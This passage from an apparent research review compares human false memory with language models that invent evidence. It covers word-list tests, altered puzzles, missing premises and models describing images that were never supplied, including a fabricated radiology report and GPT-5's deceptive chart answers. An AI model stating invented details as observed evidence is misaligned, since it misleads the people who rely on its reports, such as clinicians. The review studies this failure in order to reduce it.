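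After giving a verdict, the participants took a surprise memory test. People who had voted guilty recognised more of the statements from the prosecution's story than people who had voted not guilty. They also claimed to recognise more statements that fitted the prosecution's story but had never been in the evidence. People who had voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story.

These additions supported each person's conclusion, which fits the third prediction. It is less clear whether the conclusion or the additions came first. Pennington and Hastie (1987) acknowledge in *Explanation-Based Decision Making* that people might have chosen a verdict first and then built a story to justify it. The researchers also did not assign verdicts at random, so someone who misremembered the evidence early on might have voted guilty for that reason.

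To test whether stories influence verdicts, the researchers played a 100-sentence summary of the trial to 130 students and varied the order of the evidence. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's came witness by witness, 78% of the students voted guilty. When the arrangement was reversed, only 31% did. With both sides in the order of events the figure was 59%, and with both in witness order it was 63%. Students were therefore more likely to vote for a side when its story was easier to assemble. But this experiment measured verdicts and confidence, not memory, so the false recognitions in the earlier study could still have arisen after the decision.

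The evidence is weaker for ordinary choices. *Choice-Supportive Misremembering* (Lind, Visentini and colleagues, 2017) reviewed experiments in which people chose between options such as two houses and later tried to remember their features. It found solid evidence that people credit the chosen house with an attraction of the rejected one, such as a wonderful view, but much less evidence that they remember an attraction nobody had mentioned, such as good insulation. The review covered only choices based on preference, not diagnoses or verdicts, but it is a reason not to assume that people remember false evidence for every decision they make.

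In one study in that review, people's errors favoured the option they believed they had chosen, even when they had chosen the other one. They formed this mistaken belief only after taking in the information about the options, so at least some of the distortion must have arisen when they tried to remember.

People also add events that would explain what they saw. For *A Demonstration and Comparison of Two Types of Inference-Based Memory Errors* (2001), Sharon Hannigan and Mark Reinitz showed people slides of everyday activities such as a trip to the supermarket. Some people saw an effect, such as oranges scattered over the floor, but not its cause, a shopper taking an orange from the bottom of the pile. They were more likely than people who had not seen the effect to say later that they had seen the cause. They had made a reasonable inference but remembered it as something they saw. A doctor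 would be making the same mistake if knowing that a patient had an infected lung led them to remember crackles they never heard.

In *Event Completion* (2011), Brent Strickland and Frank Keil showed people short videos that left out the moment when someone kicked a ball. If the next shot showed the ball flying away, people often reported within seconds that they had seen the kick. In later experiments, the effect was equally common in familiar and unfamiliar settings, so people can fill in a cause without a schema for that particular kind of event. A model may likewise add details because they connect two facts in the input, so typical details are not the only ones to look for in its reasoning.

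### Memories or guesses?

Someone who reports books in an office may have a false memory of seeing them, or may remember nothing about the shelves and sensibly guess that an office has books. The report would be the same in both cases.

This became a dispute after Mark Snyder and Seymour Uranowitz published *Reconstructing the Past* (1978). They had people read the life story of a woman called Betty K. Some then learned that she was now living as a lesbian, and others that she was living as a heterosexual. In a later multiple-choice test on the facts of her life, their answers leaned towards their stereotype of the sexuality they had learned about. Snyder and Uranowitz concluded that people had reconstructed Betty's past to fit the new information.

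Francis Bellezza and Gordon Bower replied with *Person Stereotypes and Memory for People* (1981). They repeated the procedure but measured people's ability to tell true statements from false ones separately from their readiness to choose a stereotyped answer. The label changed only how readily people chose stereotyped answers. They remembered the story about equally well whatever they had learned about Betty, and they used the label to guess when they couldn't remember a fact.

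The same objection applies to the juror study. People recognised more items that fitted their verdict, whether or not those items had been in the evidence, but they may only have become more willing to say yes to them.

One way to test whether people are merely guessing is to ask them what their memory is like. Lampinen, Copeland and Neuschatz (2001), in *Recollections of things schematic*, used the graduate student's office again and asked people whether they "remembered" seeing each object or merely "knew" that it had been there. People were especially likely to "remember" the atypical objects that really were in the room. After 48 hours, however, they claimed far more often to "remember" objects that had not been there. Lew and Howe also describe items that fit a schema as more prone to false recollection than items that don't. These reports of recollection suggest that people are not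 merely guessing, although they may use the word "remember" loosely when they feel sure.

Source-memory models handle guessing mathematically. Suppose people study the names of household objects, each paired with a kitchen or a bathroom, and some of the pairings are unexpected, such as shampoo in the kitchen. The test asks which room each object was in. Let *s* be the chance that a person remembers the room of an object they recognise, and let *g* be the chance that, if they don't remember, they guess the room where such an object usually belongs. The chance of a correct answer is then

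expected room: sₑ + (1 − sₑ)g

unexpected room: sᵤ + (1 − sᵤ)(1 − g)

For instance, suppose people remember the room for 30% of the expected pairings and 50% of the unexpected ones, and guess the usual room 80% of the time when they don't remember. They will answer correctly for 86% of the expected pairings (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) but only 60% of the unexpected ones (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). They score higher on the expected pairings even though they remember the unexpected ones better.

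Two scores aren't enough to work out three unknown quantities, so researchers also include objects that nobody studied. When someone wrongly claims to recognise one of these, they can't be remembering which room it was in, so their answer shows which way they tend to guess. The correction assumes that people guess in much the same way about the objects they did study.

*Remedying the Metamemory Expectancy Illusion in Source Monitoring* (Schaper, Bayen and Hey, 2022) reports that, after this correction, people typically have better source memory for unexpected pairings. The usual explanation is that an unexpected pairing, such as shampoo in a kitchen, attracts attention, so people process it more thoroughly. People predict better memory for expected pairings, partly because these are easier to take in and they mistake that ease for good memory.

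Schaper and colleagues tried to correct this misjudgement in an experiment with 144 people. Half of them had to try to recall each object's room before predicting how well they would remember it. They then stopped favouring the expected pairings in their predictions and no longer chose mostly unexpected pairings to study again. Although they became better at judging their own memory, their source memory hardly changed.

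The evidence suggests that people sometimes guess and sometimes sincerely remember things that were never shown. Guessing probably explains a good part of the results in studies that report only raw recognition rates, including some of the most famous ones. It is a weaker explanation for false memories that people describe as recollections. The distinction matters for fabricated evidence mainly because the two errors may need different remedies. Permission to answer "I don't know" should help a doctor who is only guessing that a patient had crackles, but it may do little for one who sincerely remembers hearing them.

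### What raises and lowers the error rate

Warnings about the word-list illusion work best if people hear them before they study the lists. In *Associative False Recognition Occurs without Strategic Criterion Shifts* (2001), David Gallo, Roediger and McDermott found that a warning given after study, just before the test, made little difference. Someone warned in advance can work out the missing word while the list is still available and note that it isn't there. Someone warned later can try to be careful but has no list to check. A late warning might be more useful to a model, which can usually go back to the text.

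**Delay.** False memories of missing words can last for weeks or months. In some of the studies that Coane and colleagues review, they outlasted memories of the words people had studied, but in others they did not. False recollections of the office also increased over 48 hours. But false memories can form without a long delay, as they did with the missing kick.

Older adults are more prone to errors that fit a schema. In *Aging Weakens Memory for Schema-Deviant Objects*, Xu and Huan (2026) tested 26 people aged 18 to 26 and 29 people aged 59 to 75. In each trial, participants first saw part of an object, such as a pair of rabbit ears, and imagined the rest. They then saw the complete object, which could be an ordinary rabbit, a magician's hat with rabbit ears or a tiger with rabbit ears. In the memory test, people who recognised the ears were asked which of the three objects they had seen.

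When the right answer was something like the hat, the older group chose the ordinary rabbit 14% of the time and the younger group 4%. When it was something like the tiger, the figures were 16% and 7%. Both groups chose the wrong strange object less often than the ordinary one. The older group correctly identified 91% of the ordinary objects, 84% of those like the hat and 76% of those like the tiger.

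This appears to conflict with the finding that people have better source memory for unexpected things. Xu and Huan did not correct for guessing, which could account for the difference. An older person who had forgotten the object might well choose the most normal of the three, and be right whenever the original had been normal. The older group also included people who scored as low as 22 out of 30 on a cognitive screening test, where 26 is a common threshold for normal performance, so healthy ageing may not explain the whole gap.

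**Being forced to invent an answer.** In *Interviewing Witnesses* (2001), Maria Zaragoza and colleagues studied what happens when an interviewer won't accept "I don't know". They showed people a film clip and then asked about things that had not happened in it. In one scene, a boy falls but does not bleed. The interviewer asked where he was bleeding and insisted on an answer, so a participant might eventually say "his knee".

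At that moment, participants usually know they are guessing. A week later, some remembered their inventions as part of the film, and they did so more often and more confidently if the interviewer had told them the invented answer was right. That brief confirmation also made them more likely to mention the invented event unprompted one to two months later. Jennifer Ackil and Zaragoza had already found in *Memorial Consequences of Forced Confabulation* (1998) that both children and college students came to remember some of their forced inventions, and that the youngest children were the most susceptible.

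Gemini, too, was under pressure to give an answer when it invented the FLT3 mutation. The human experiments suggest that such pressure can lead people to give an answer that has no basis and later treat it as evidence. In people, treating the answer as evidence depends on losing track of where it came from, whereas a model that wrote its guess as a finding could take it for evidence a few lines later.

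## Human memory tests given to language models

Several research groups have given language models the tests that produce false memories in people, usually leaving the list in the prompt when they ask the model about it.

### Word lists that stay in the prompt

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (April 2025) 120 words from eight of the standard lists. The lures were related words missing from the lists, such as "sleep" for a list with "bed", "rest" and "tired". GPT-4.1 accepted all the studied words as words it had been given, along with 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of other unstudied words.

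Cao and colleagues call GPT-4.1's result highly consistent with the human illusion, which seems too generous. People in Roediger and McDermott's experiments accepted lures about as often as words they had heard, whereas GPT-4.1 accepted lures about a ninth as often as words it had studied. The eight lists have one lure each, so an 11.4% acceptance rate is just under one lure per test, and GPT-4.1's error rate on other words would account for almost half of that. The effect is in the same direction as in people but far smaller. Two small open models in the same study, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, accepted every studied word and no lures.

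Larger models accepted almost no lures in another test of this kind. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) put 12 word lists in the first message of a conversation and then asked 168 questions about individual words. They repeated the test with 30 versions of the prompt. People accept about 70% of the lures from these lists, but Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2 72B accepted none, and Llama 3.1 70B accepted about 1%. Two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, accepted 7% and 20%, although neither accepted any unrelated words.

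Qwen2 7B accepted about 32% of the lures, the highest rate in the study, but it also accepted about 33% of unrelated words. It too often answered that a word had been on a list. Without the unrelated words for comparison, it would have appeared to have the strongest illusion.

Barman and colleagues tested a language model and simpler memory systems on the same 24 lists. They put each list in Qwen2.5-7B's prompt and asked whether the missing word, or lure, was in it. The model rejected all 24 lures. They also tested a vector database, which stores text as vectors and finds entries with similar meanings. For each list, they averaged the vectors of the studied words and accepted any word close enough to that average. This system accepted 14 of the 24 lures (58.3%). A second system based on similarity of meaning accepted 5 (20.8%), and a keyword search, which matches exact words, accepted none.

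*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, points out that 58.3% is close to the human rate of about 55%. The group chose a threshold at which the system accepted no unrelated words, then counted the lures it accepted, without tuning it to match people. But a different threshold would have given a different rate, so the close match is weak evidence that human memory works in the same way. The two papers also give different thresholds for the same result, 0.82 and 0.864. Comparing the systems with each other is more useful. Those that judged only by similarity of meaning accepted lures, while the language model that had the exact words did not.

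One large study complicates this account. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 psychological tests to 54 open models with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. On the word-list test, the models accepted fewer lures than people did (45.1% on average, compared with 76.5%) but a similar share of unrelated words (about 29%, compared with about 31%).

Many of these models could barely do the task. Only 21 accepted studied words reliably more often than unrelated new ones. In those 21, the illusion was nearly as strong as in people, with the acceptance rate for lures about 40 percentage points higher than for unrelated words, compared with 46 points in people. The gap was still about 35 points in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores that de Langis and colleagues found in models of that size.

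If the lists were in view throughout, this is good evidence that some models show the illusion even when they could check the words against them. A different word-learning test in the same battery did keep the written list visible, and models still wrongly recognised 28.1% of unlisted words, compared with 4.3% for people, who had to rely on memory.

### Removing access to the exact words

The best evidence that access to the list matters comes from an experiment that removed that access. Most language models store a separate entry for each piece of text they have read and use a mechanism called *attention* to look up individual entries. Some newer *hybrid* models also have a *recurrent state*, a fixed-size summary that they update as they read.

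Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, had hybrid models read a word list, deleted either the separate entries or the summary, and then asked whether a particular word had been in the list. They tested models from the Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 families. With both kinds of storage intact, all six models rejected every lure. With only the summary left, they accepted between 29% and 99%:

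| Model, with only the summary left | Studied words accepted | Lures accepted | Unrelated words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 98% | 87% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 93% | 89% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 48% | 29% | 1% |
| Falcon-H1 3B | 72% | 45% | 0% |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 99% | 99% | 18% |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 100% | 72% | 0% |

In several of these models, the result looked much more like the human illusion. The summary preserved what the list was about but not the exact words in it. On a separate task, the models could almost never use the summary to look up a specific value they had read, even in a short list.

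The summary also led models to accept new words made from parts of listed words. After reading a list that included "sunflower" and "moonlight", a model might accept "sunlight" as a word from the list. With only the summary, Qwen3.5 4B accepted 32% of such recombined words. When the list contained only one of the two parts, it accepted 18% or 5%, depending on which part. The pattern was less consistent than with related words. Qwen3.5 27B accepted about half of the test words whether the list had contained both parts or just one.

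Deleting part of a model's storage puts it in an abnormal state, so some errors may come from the damage itself, as the reverse experiment shows. With only the separate entries left, Qwen3.5 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Falcon-H1 3B accepted at most 5% of lures. But Falcon-H1 7B accepted 60% of lures and 56% of unrelated words, so it had developed a general bias toward answering yes. Afendulev and colleagues also treat this model's results with caution.

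Even so, the experiment supports the prediction that an exact record prevents false additions. The intact models had the same summaries as the damaged ones and still rejected every lure. The experiment also suggests that the illusion might return in ordinary use if software shortens a patient's record to save space. The model may then have only the equivalent of the summary, which records that this was a pneumonia case but not whether anyone heard crackles.

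### Real details in false combinations

GPT-4.1 made far more mistakes when the test items recombined things it had read. For example, if it read a list that placed the hammer in the attic and the lamp in the cellar, a recombined question would be "Is the hammer in the cellar?" The list includes both the hammer and the cellar but doesn't pair them.

Cao and colleagues used generated names for the objects and places, so the model's general knowledge could do little to make one pair more plausible than another. They varied the number of places paired with each object, and the number of objects paired with each place, from 1 to 20. In each of five runs, GPT-4.1 studied 980 pairs and then judged those pairs and 980 false ones, all in one conversation.

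| Questions | True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items with 1 association | 97.0% | 16.9% | 2.84 | −0.46 |
| Items with 20 associations | 98.8% | 52.5% | 2.19 | −1.16 |
| First 280 in each run | 95.5% | 12.7% | 2.83 | −0.28 |
| Last 280 in each run | 99.0% | 64.9% | 1.92 | −1.35 |

GPT-4.1 still recognised the true pairs almost perfectly when each item had 20 associations, but it also accepted more than half of the false ones. The formula for sensitivity gives

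1 association: d′ = z(0.970) − z(0.169) = 1.881 + 0.958 ≈ 2.84

20 associations: d′ = z(0.988) − z(0.525) = 2.257 − 0.063 ≈ 2.19

The criterion *c* also moved from −0.46 to −1.16, meaning GPT-4.1 became more inclined to accept a pair. If sensitivity had stayed at 2.84 while hits rose to 98.8%, the false alarm rate would have risen to only about 28%. It rose to 52.5% because GPT-4.1 also became worse at telling true pairs from false ones.

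This calculation assumes that the model's scores for true and false pairs are equally spread out, but they weren't. Cao and colleagues scored each pair by comparing the probabilities that GPT-4.1 gave to "old" and "new". The scores for false pairs varied about twice as much as those for true pairs when items had one association, and about four times as much when they had 20. A measure that allows for unequal spread was also lower at 20 associations than at its peak, but neither measure fell steadily as associations increased. The rise in false alarms is therefore clearer than the exact loss of sensitivity.

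The published description of the materials is also inconsistent. It gives 20 objects and 20 places for each level, which make only 400 possible pairs. If each object went with 20 places, the study list would have included all 400, leaving no false pairs to test. At 12 associations, there would be only 160 unused pairs for 240 false items. GPT-4.1 responded very differently to studied and false pairs at the highest level, so the false pairs probably weren't just studied pairs with the wrong label. The figures for the two highest levels still need checking against the released data, but the rise in false alarms had already begun at three associations.

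**A longer conversation had a similar effect.** Between the first and last 280 questions of a run, false alarms rose from 12.7% to 64.9%, while hits rose slightly. GPT-4.1 was about equally likely to accept a false pair after saying "old" as after saying "new", so it wasn't just repeating its previous answer. False alarms may have risen because the questions became part of the input. By the end of a run, the conversation contained hundreds of questions about false pairs, so the objects and places in each new question had appeared many more times than in the original list. The experiment can't separate the effect of this repetition from that of a longer context in general.

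People make similar errors. In a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross, which Cao and colleagues use for comparison, false alarms rose from 9% to 22% as the number of associations increased from one to four, but hits did not consistently fall. In an older experiment, hits fell as well. The similarity between people and models is more convincing here than for the word lists, although the human experiments used fewer than 20 associations.

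The result also helps to choose between theories of memory. In ACT-R, a well-known model of human memory, an item's associations compete, so a true pair should become harder to recognise as its items gain more associations. But GPT-4.1's evidence for true pairs grew slightly stronger. Global matching predicts the result better. It scores a pair by summing its similarities to everything in the list, so false pairs made from frequently repeated parts should look increasingly familiar.

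Fabricated evidence about a patient can consist entirely of real details. For example, a model reading several patients' notes might attribute one patient's test result to another. Similarly, in Heyman and Zylberberg's graph problems, models invented connections between points that were both in the input. Searching the file for the word "crackles" would not catch a false report of crackles if another patient really had them. The check has to cover the whole statement, including which patient it describes.

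### Who supplied the word?

Ranjan and colleagues used a word-pair task to test whether models can tell the user's words from their own. When the user supplied the second word of a pair, the model had to copy it before judging where it had come from. For example, if the user gave "bed" and "dream", the model had to write "dream". The researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 and four versions of Gemma 3.

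When asked right after each pair who had supplied the second word, every model correctly identified all of its own words. Results for the user's words varied more, largely because models sometimes failed to copy them. When Gemma 3 12B had to do the whole task in one reply, it wrote a different word from the user's in 63.2% of cases. If the user supplies "dream" and the model writes "pillow", the question of who supplied the second word has no clear answer.

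Once the researchers accounted for these copying failures, most models identified the source of the user's words almost perfectly. Gemma 3 12B was an exception. When the task was split over several turns, it copied far more accurately but correctly attributed only 53.5% of the words it had copied, little better than chance.

The pattern reversed when the models worked through a series of 10 or 20 pairs before answering the source questions. Without feedback, average accuracy for the models' own words fell from 100% to the 38% mentioned earlier, about half the figure for the user's words. Copying failures no longer explained the errors, because the models identified the user as the source of correctly copied words only 79% of the time.

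In a reasoning trace, crediting the user with the model's own words is the more dangerous mistake, because it can make a guess look like evidence. But this "delay" differed from a delay for a person, because the earlier exchanges were part of the same conversation and the model could look up the answer if they were still in the context window. The researchers left the context length at the software's default, so the earliest exchanges may not always have been available.

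Telling the models whether each answer was right didn't solve the problem. Their accuracy became almost equal for the two sources, at about 57%, but they made more copying errors. Gemma 3 12B began to give the wrong source more often than the right one. Llama 3.3 70B became better at identifying sources, but it then tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

People are more likely to think they read a word they only imagined if it is closely related to other words. In the models, relatedness had almost no effect on source judgements, and it slightly reduced copying failures in the first experiment. A model can therefore lose track of where a detail came from even when no schema makes the detail seem especially plausible. This would help explain how a model could make an odd guess and later treat it as fact in its reasoning trace.

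### Answering a question is different from reasoning freely

All these recognition tests specify exactly what the model should check. "Was 'sleep' in the list?" is a yes-or-no question about one word. A model writing a diagnosis isn't asked whether the note mentions crackles. It could answer that question correctly every time and still cite crackles that aren't in the note when explaining why the patient has pneumonia.

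Most of the tests also prevented the model from reasoning at length. De Langis and colleagues left out reasoning models and step-by-step prompts because the human tests are meant to measure quick responses. Afendulev and colleagues skipped the reasoning stage in models that had one. Only three of the 54 models that Hou and colleagues tested reasoned before answering. Extra reasoning might let a model check the list more carefully, but would also give it more room to introduce something that isn't on it.

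Tests in which models have to produce words are closer to the problem of fabricated evidence than yes-or-no questions are. In the word-learning test with the visible list, Hou and colleagues also gave cues to help the models recall the words. The models produced an average of 19 words that were not on the list, compared with about one for people. Some models may have treated the cues as requests for any suitable words, not just words from the list, but the result still suggests that a low false alarm rate on yes-or-no questions may not carry over to tasks in which the model writes freely.

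The standard word lists also appear in decades of published research. A model may have learned in training that "sleep" is the trick answer to a list about beds and dreams, which could help it much as a warning might help a person. Such knowledge did not keep the hybrid models from failing once they lost access to the exact list, but it could still make a model look more careful than it would be with an unfamiliar patient's notes.

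These studies are also weak evidence about the most capable models now in use. The Qwen3.5 models are the newest tested on word lists, and GPT-4.1 is the only closed model in any of the experiments. Newer models may well do better on short lists, where several older ones already make no errors. A more useful test would follow Arkes and Harkness's experiments on people by having the model diagnose a patient from a note and then checking which symptoms it reports that were not in the note.

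## Experiments that change or withhold part of a model's input

When researchers control a model's input, they know what the input leaves out and can count what the model adds. In some experiments, they changed one condition of a familiar problem. In others, they removed evidence that a question depends on or required an answer that the input couldn't support. Most of these experiments score the final answer, so they provide only indirect evidence about reasoning traces unless the researchers also examined the traces.

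### Familiar problems with one condition changed

The answer to a classic puzzle about breeding rabbits is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) rewrote the puzzle so that the rabbits were "permanently infertile" and their number never changed. A reasoning model, trained to write a long trace before it answers, treated the infertility as temporary and gave the Fibonacci sequence. A model without that training followed the condition as stated and answered correctly.

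Schema theories predict that a model will fill gaps with typical details, but here the input stated an unusual fact and the model replaced it with the usual one.

The full test has 164 altered problems, 84 from competition mathematics and 80 puzzles. For the mathematics, GPT-4o mini proposed unusual new conditions, o4-mini filtered out faulty ones, and a person with mathematical expertise checked the rest. Each new condition had to change the answer. Jang and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that lacked long reasoning, or ran one model with its reasoning on and off. A grading model judged whether the opening paragraphs of each response took the altered condition into account.

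| Altered puzzles | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on | Noticed the condition, off | Noticed the condition, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 84.2% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 86.2% | 97.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 89.3% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

With reasoning on, the two Qwen3 models noticed the condition more often but gave far fewer correct answers, so they can't simply have overlooked it. Reasoning made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, and the reasoning model QwQ 32B solved more of the puzzles than its non-reasoning counterpart (38.4% against 30.2%).

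A wrong answer could come from an arithmetic mistake, so it doesn't prove that the model invented anything. To look for a drift towards the familiar problem, Jang and colleagues measured whether each paragraph of a trace was closer in wording to the original solution or to the correct new one. In reasoning models' wrong answers, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the trace went on. The measure is crude because the two solutions share much of their vocabulary, but the trend is what one would expect if the models gradually reverted to the familiar problem.

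Models often justified the change by treating the odd condition as a typing or translation error. One prompt stated that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated that statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. It is reasonable to suspect an error when a famous puzzle contains one strange word, but the model could have pointed out the possible error and solved the puzzle as written.

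**Hints recovered only some of the lost accuracy.** Qwen3 32B solved 72.8% of a set of original competition problems but only 29.6% of the altered versions. Jang and colleagues tried three hints, which told the model that the problem contained no errors or that it should follow the conditions as given. These raised accuracy on the altered versions to between 36.0% and 42.7%.

Cutting the reasoning short had a larger effect. When the researchers stopped the trace after 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments), accuracy rose to 51.5% on the altered problems and fell to 28.7% on the originals. The model needed long reasoning for the hard problems, but this also gave it more opportunity to reason its way to disregarding an unusual condition.

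### Questions with a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, deleted information instead of changing it. From each of 582 school mathematics problems, they removed a number needed for the solution. For example, a question about how far a runner goes in a week might omit how often he runs. They counted a model as abstaining only if it identified the missing information and then declined to answer or asked for it.

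DeepSeek-R1 abstained on only 16.5% of these questions. Yet in 95.5% of them, its trace included doubt that the problem could be solved, on average by about the second step. It kept reasoning anyway, and its responses averaged 3,246 tokens, compared with 1,226 for the complete versions. When Fan and colleagues asked it only "What is the value of a?", it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

A model that doubted every problem would also reach a suspicion rate near 100%, so the rate needs a comparison with complete questions. The wording of the traces allows a rough comparison. DeepSeek-R1 used words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per response when a number was missing and about 4 times when the question was complete. Responses to the incomplete questions were longer, but even after adjusting for length, these words were roughly four times as frequent. The model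 was therefore probably responding to the missing number and not just doubting every problem.

Long reasoning did not always lead to fewer abstentions. OpenAI's o1 abstained on 55.7% of the questions, the highest rate the paper reports on this set, while OpenAI's o3-mini abstained on only 23.7%. The five models without long reasoning abstained on 44.0% to 54.5%. These differences suggest that training matters more than whether a model writes a long trace.

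A small training experiment supports this. Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. After this training, the model wrote longer answers to the school problems and abstained less often when a number was missing.

A model can fail this test without fabricating evidence. If it writes "assuming he runs once a week" and then gives an answer, it fails, even though it openly marked the assumption. The study is better evidence about what happens after a model notices a gap, whereas theories of human memory mostly explain why people don't notice that a detail is their own addition. DeepSeek-R1 usually expressed doubt and answered anyway, so prompting it to check its sources more carefully might not have changed much.

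### Images that were never supplied

Deleting a number leaves most of a problem intact, but Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues removed all the evidence in *Mirage* (2026). They wrote 200 questions about images, in 20 categories ranging from X-rays to licence plates, and sent them to models without any image. One question asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray".

The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they answered more than 60% of the time without expressing uncertainty or mentioning that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a *mirage*. When they added an instruction that developers often use to improve accuracy, telling the model to base its statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. This may be because the instruction implies that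 there is an image.

These rates depend on how the researchers scored the answers. GPT-5 checked only whether a response mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty, so a confident answer from general knowledge would have counted as a mirage even if it described no image. The models also behaved better in their chat interfaces than through the API. That difference disappeared when a prompt stated that there was one attachment.

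Some training can make mirages much rarer. OpenAI trained the reasoning version of GPT-5 on requests with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5, released in August 2025, reports a test that used questions about charts with the charts removed. The model gave deceptive answers to 9% of the questions, compared with 87% for the earlier model o3.

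In tests by Asadi and colleagues, GPT-5 still invented detailed answers, including a full radiology report on a chest X-ray that didn't exist. Their questions and grader differed from OpenAI's, so the rates aren't directly comparable. A low rate on chart questions may not carry over to questions about other images.

**The invented descriptions resemble descriptions of real images.** Asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney tissue, citing its filtering units and tubules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle with branching fibres. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a missing photograph of a crowd. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the descriptions in these traces and those that models wrote when they had an image. They based this finding on their own reading of the traces, not on a blind test in which readers tried to tell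 the two apart.

The final answers can also be right. On six widely used tests of visual understanding, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy when the researchers removed the images. Many answers could be predicted from the wording of the questions, patterns in the tests, or test questions that were in the training data. But the models often didn't mention such clues and instead described an image that would support the chosen answer.

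This fits the prediction that additions support a conclusion the model already favours, but the researchers didn't assign the conclusion. To test the prediction directly, they would need to suggest different answers to the same question and see whether the imagined image changed to match.

Asadi and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 the same questions with a note that the image had been removed and an instruction to make its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three tests in this comparison. They suggest that a model behaving as though an image is present can draw on patterns that it doesn't use when openly guessing. The note may also just have made the model more cautious. In either case, a developer who removed every mirage might see a lower score on these tests, even though the model had become more honest.

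### Filling in the missing image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain mirages as *imputation*, the statistical term for replacing a missing value with an estimate. Their argument starts with the usual training method, in which each example contains a question, an image and an answer, and the model learns to give the answer a high probability.

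A model can do quite well at this without looking at the image. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. The best model that uses the image has an average training error of H(A | Q, V), which is the uncertainty that remains about the answer when both the question and the image are known. The best model that ignores the image has an error of H(A | Q). The cost of ignoring it is the difference:

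H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose an image always settles a yes-or-no question. If the wording leaves both answers equally likely, a model that ignores the image loses one bit per question. The loss falls to 0.47 bits if the wording makes "yes" 90% likely, and to 0.08 bits at 99%. Training on questions with such predictable answers therefore gives little reward for using the image.

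The training examples also never show what to do when the image is missing, so the training error is the same whatever the model does then. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it averages over the images that usually accompany such a question:

P(answer | question, no image) = Σ P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question)

The equation sums over possible images. If 60% of the pictures a model had seen with questions about moles showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, the model would answer "melanoma" about 60% of the time when given no picture. This is a mathematical version of what schema theorists call a default value. The equation assumes, but doesn't prove, that models behave this way.

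Ahmed and colleagues then simplify the average to the single most likely image. Results from Asadi and colleagues fit the full average better. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a missing medical image, 200 times for each of five types, such as a skin mole or a chest X-ray. The model gave a range of diagnoses for each type, but some came up repeatedly, which partly supports the prediction that the same additions recur across samples.

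**The imagined images often showed serious disease.** "Normal" was one of the most common single answers, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered it. The most frequent included melanoma, other cancers and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Ahmed and colleagues didn't measure this tendency again, but their account could explain it. People tend to collect and publish images that show something noteworthy, so a model's expectations will lean towards such findings.

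This complicates the prediction that models add typical details, because a detail that is unusual in a clinic may be typical of a model's training data. A melanoma that a model invents, for example, could be atypical of moles but typical of the pictures of moles the model learned from. To test this, researchers would need to measure the training data separately. Otherwise they could explain almost any invention afterwards by assuming that it was common in the data.

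The prompt may also have contributed. It included the phrase "your final diagnosis", which suggests there is something to diagnose, and people who send in a picture of a mole often have a reason to worry about it. Varying the question while leaving out the image would help separate these influences from the effect of the training data.

### Teaching or telling a model to decline

If mirages arise because training never covers missing evidence, training on examples of missing evidence should reduce them. Ahmed and colleagues tested ten open models with blank images and with real images unrelated to the question. Before extra training, the models answered as though the image supported the question in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases. After the researchers trained them to answer when the image was valid and decline when it was blank or unrelated, the rate fell to between 2.9% and 18.1%.

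They also tried other kinds of training and several prompts on one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, using a smaller set of questions:

| Change to Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Mirages on blank or wrong images | Valid images declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Instruction to abstain without evidence | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Prompt to judge first whether the image supports the question | 0.8% | 71.4% |
| Training on valid images only | 96.4% | 0.0% |
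| Training to decline unanswerable questions about valid images | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| Training on valid, blank and wrong images | 6.1% | 22.2% |

More training on ordinary examples made the problem much worse, and general practice at declining didn't solve it. The model needed examples in which the image itself was the problem, which fits the account of why mirages arise. OpenAI's result with GPT-5 is also consistent with this, since OpenAI had trained that model on requests with missing content.

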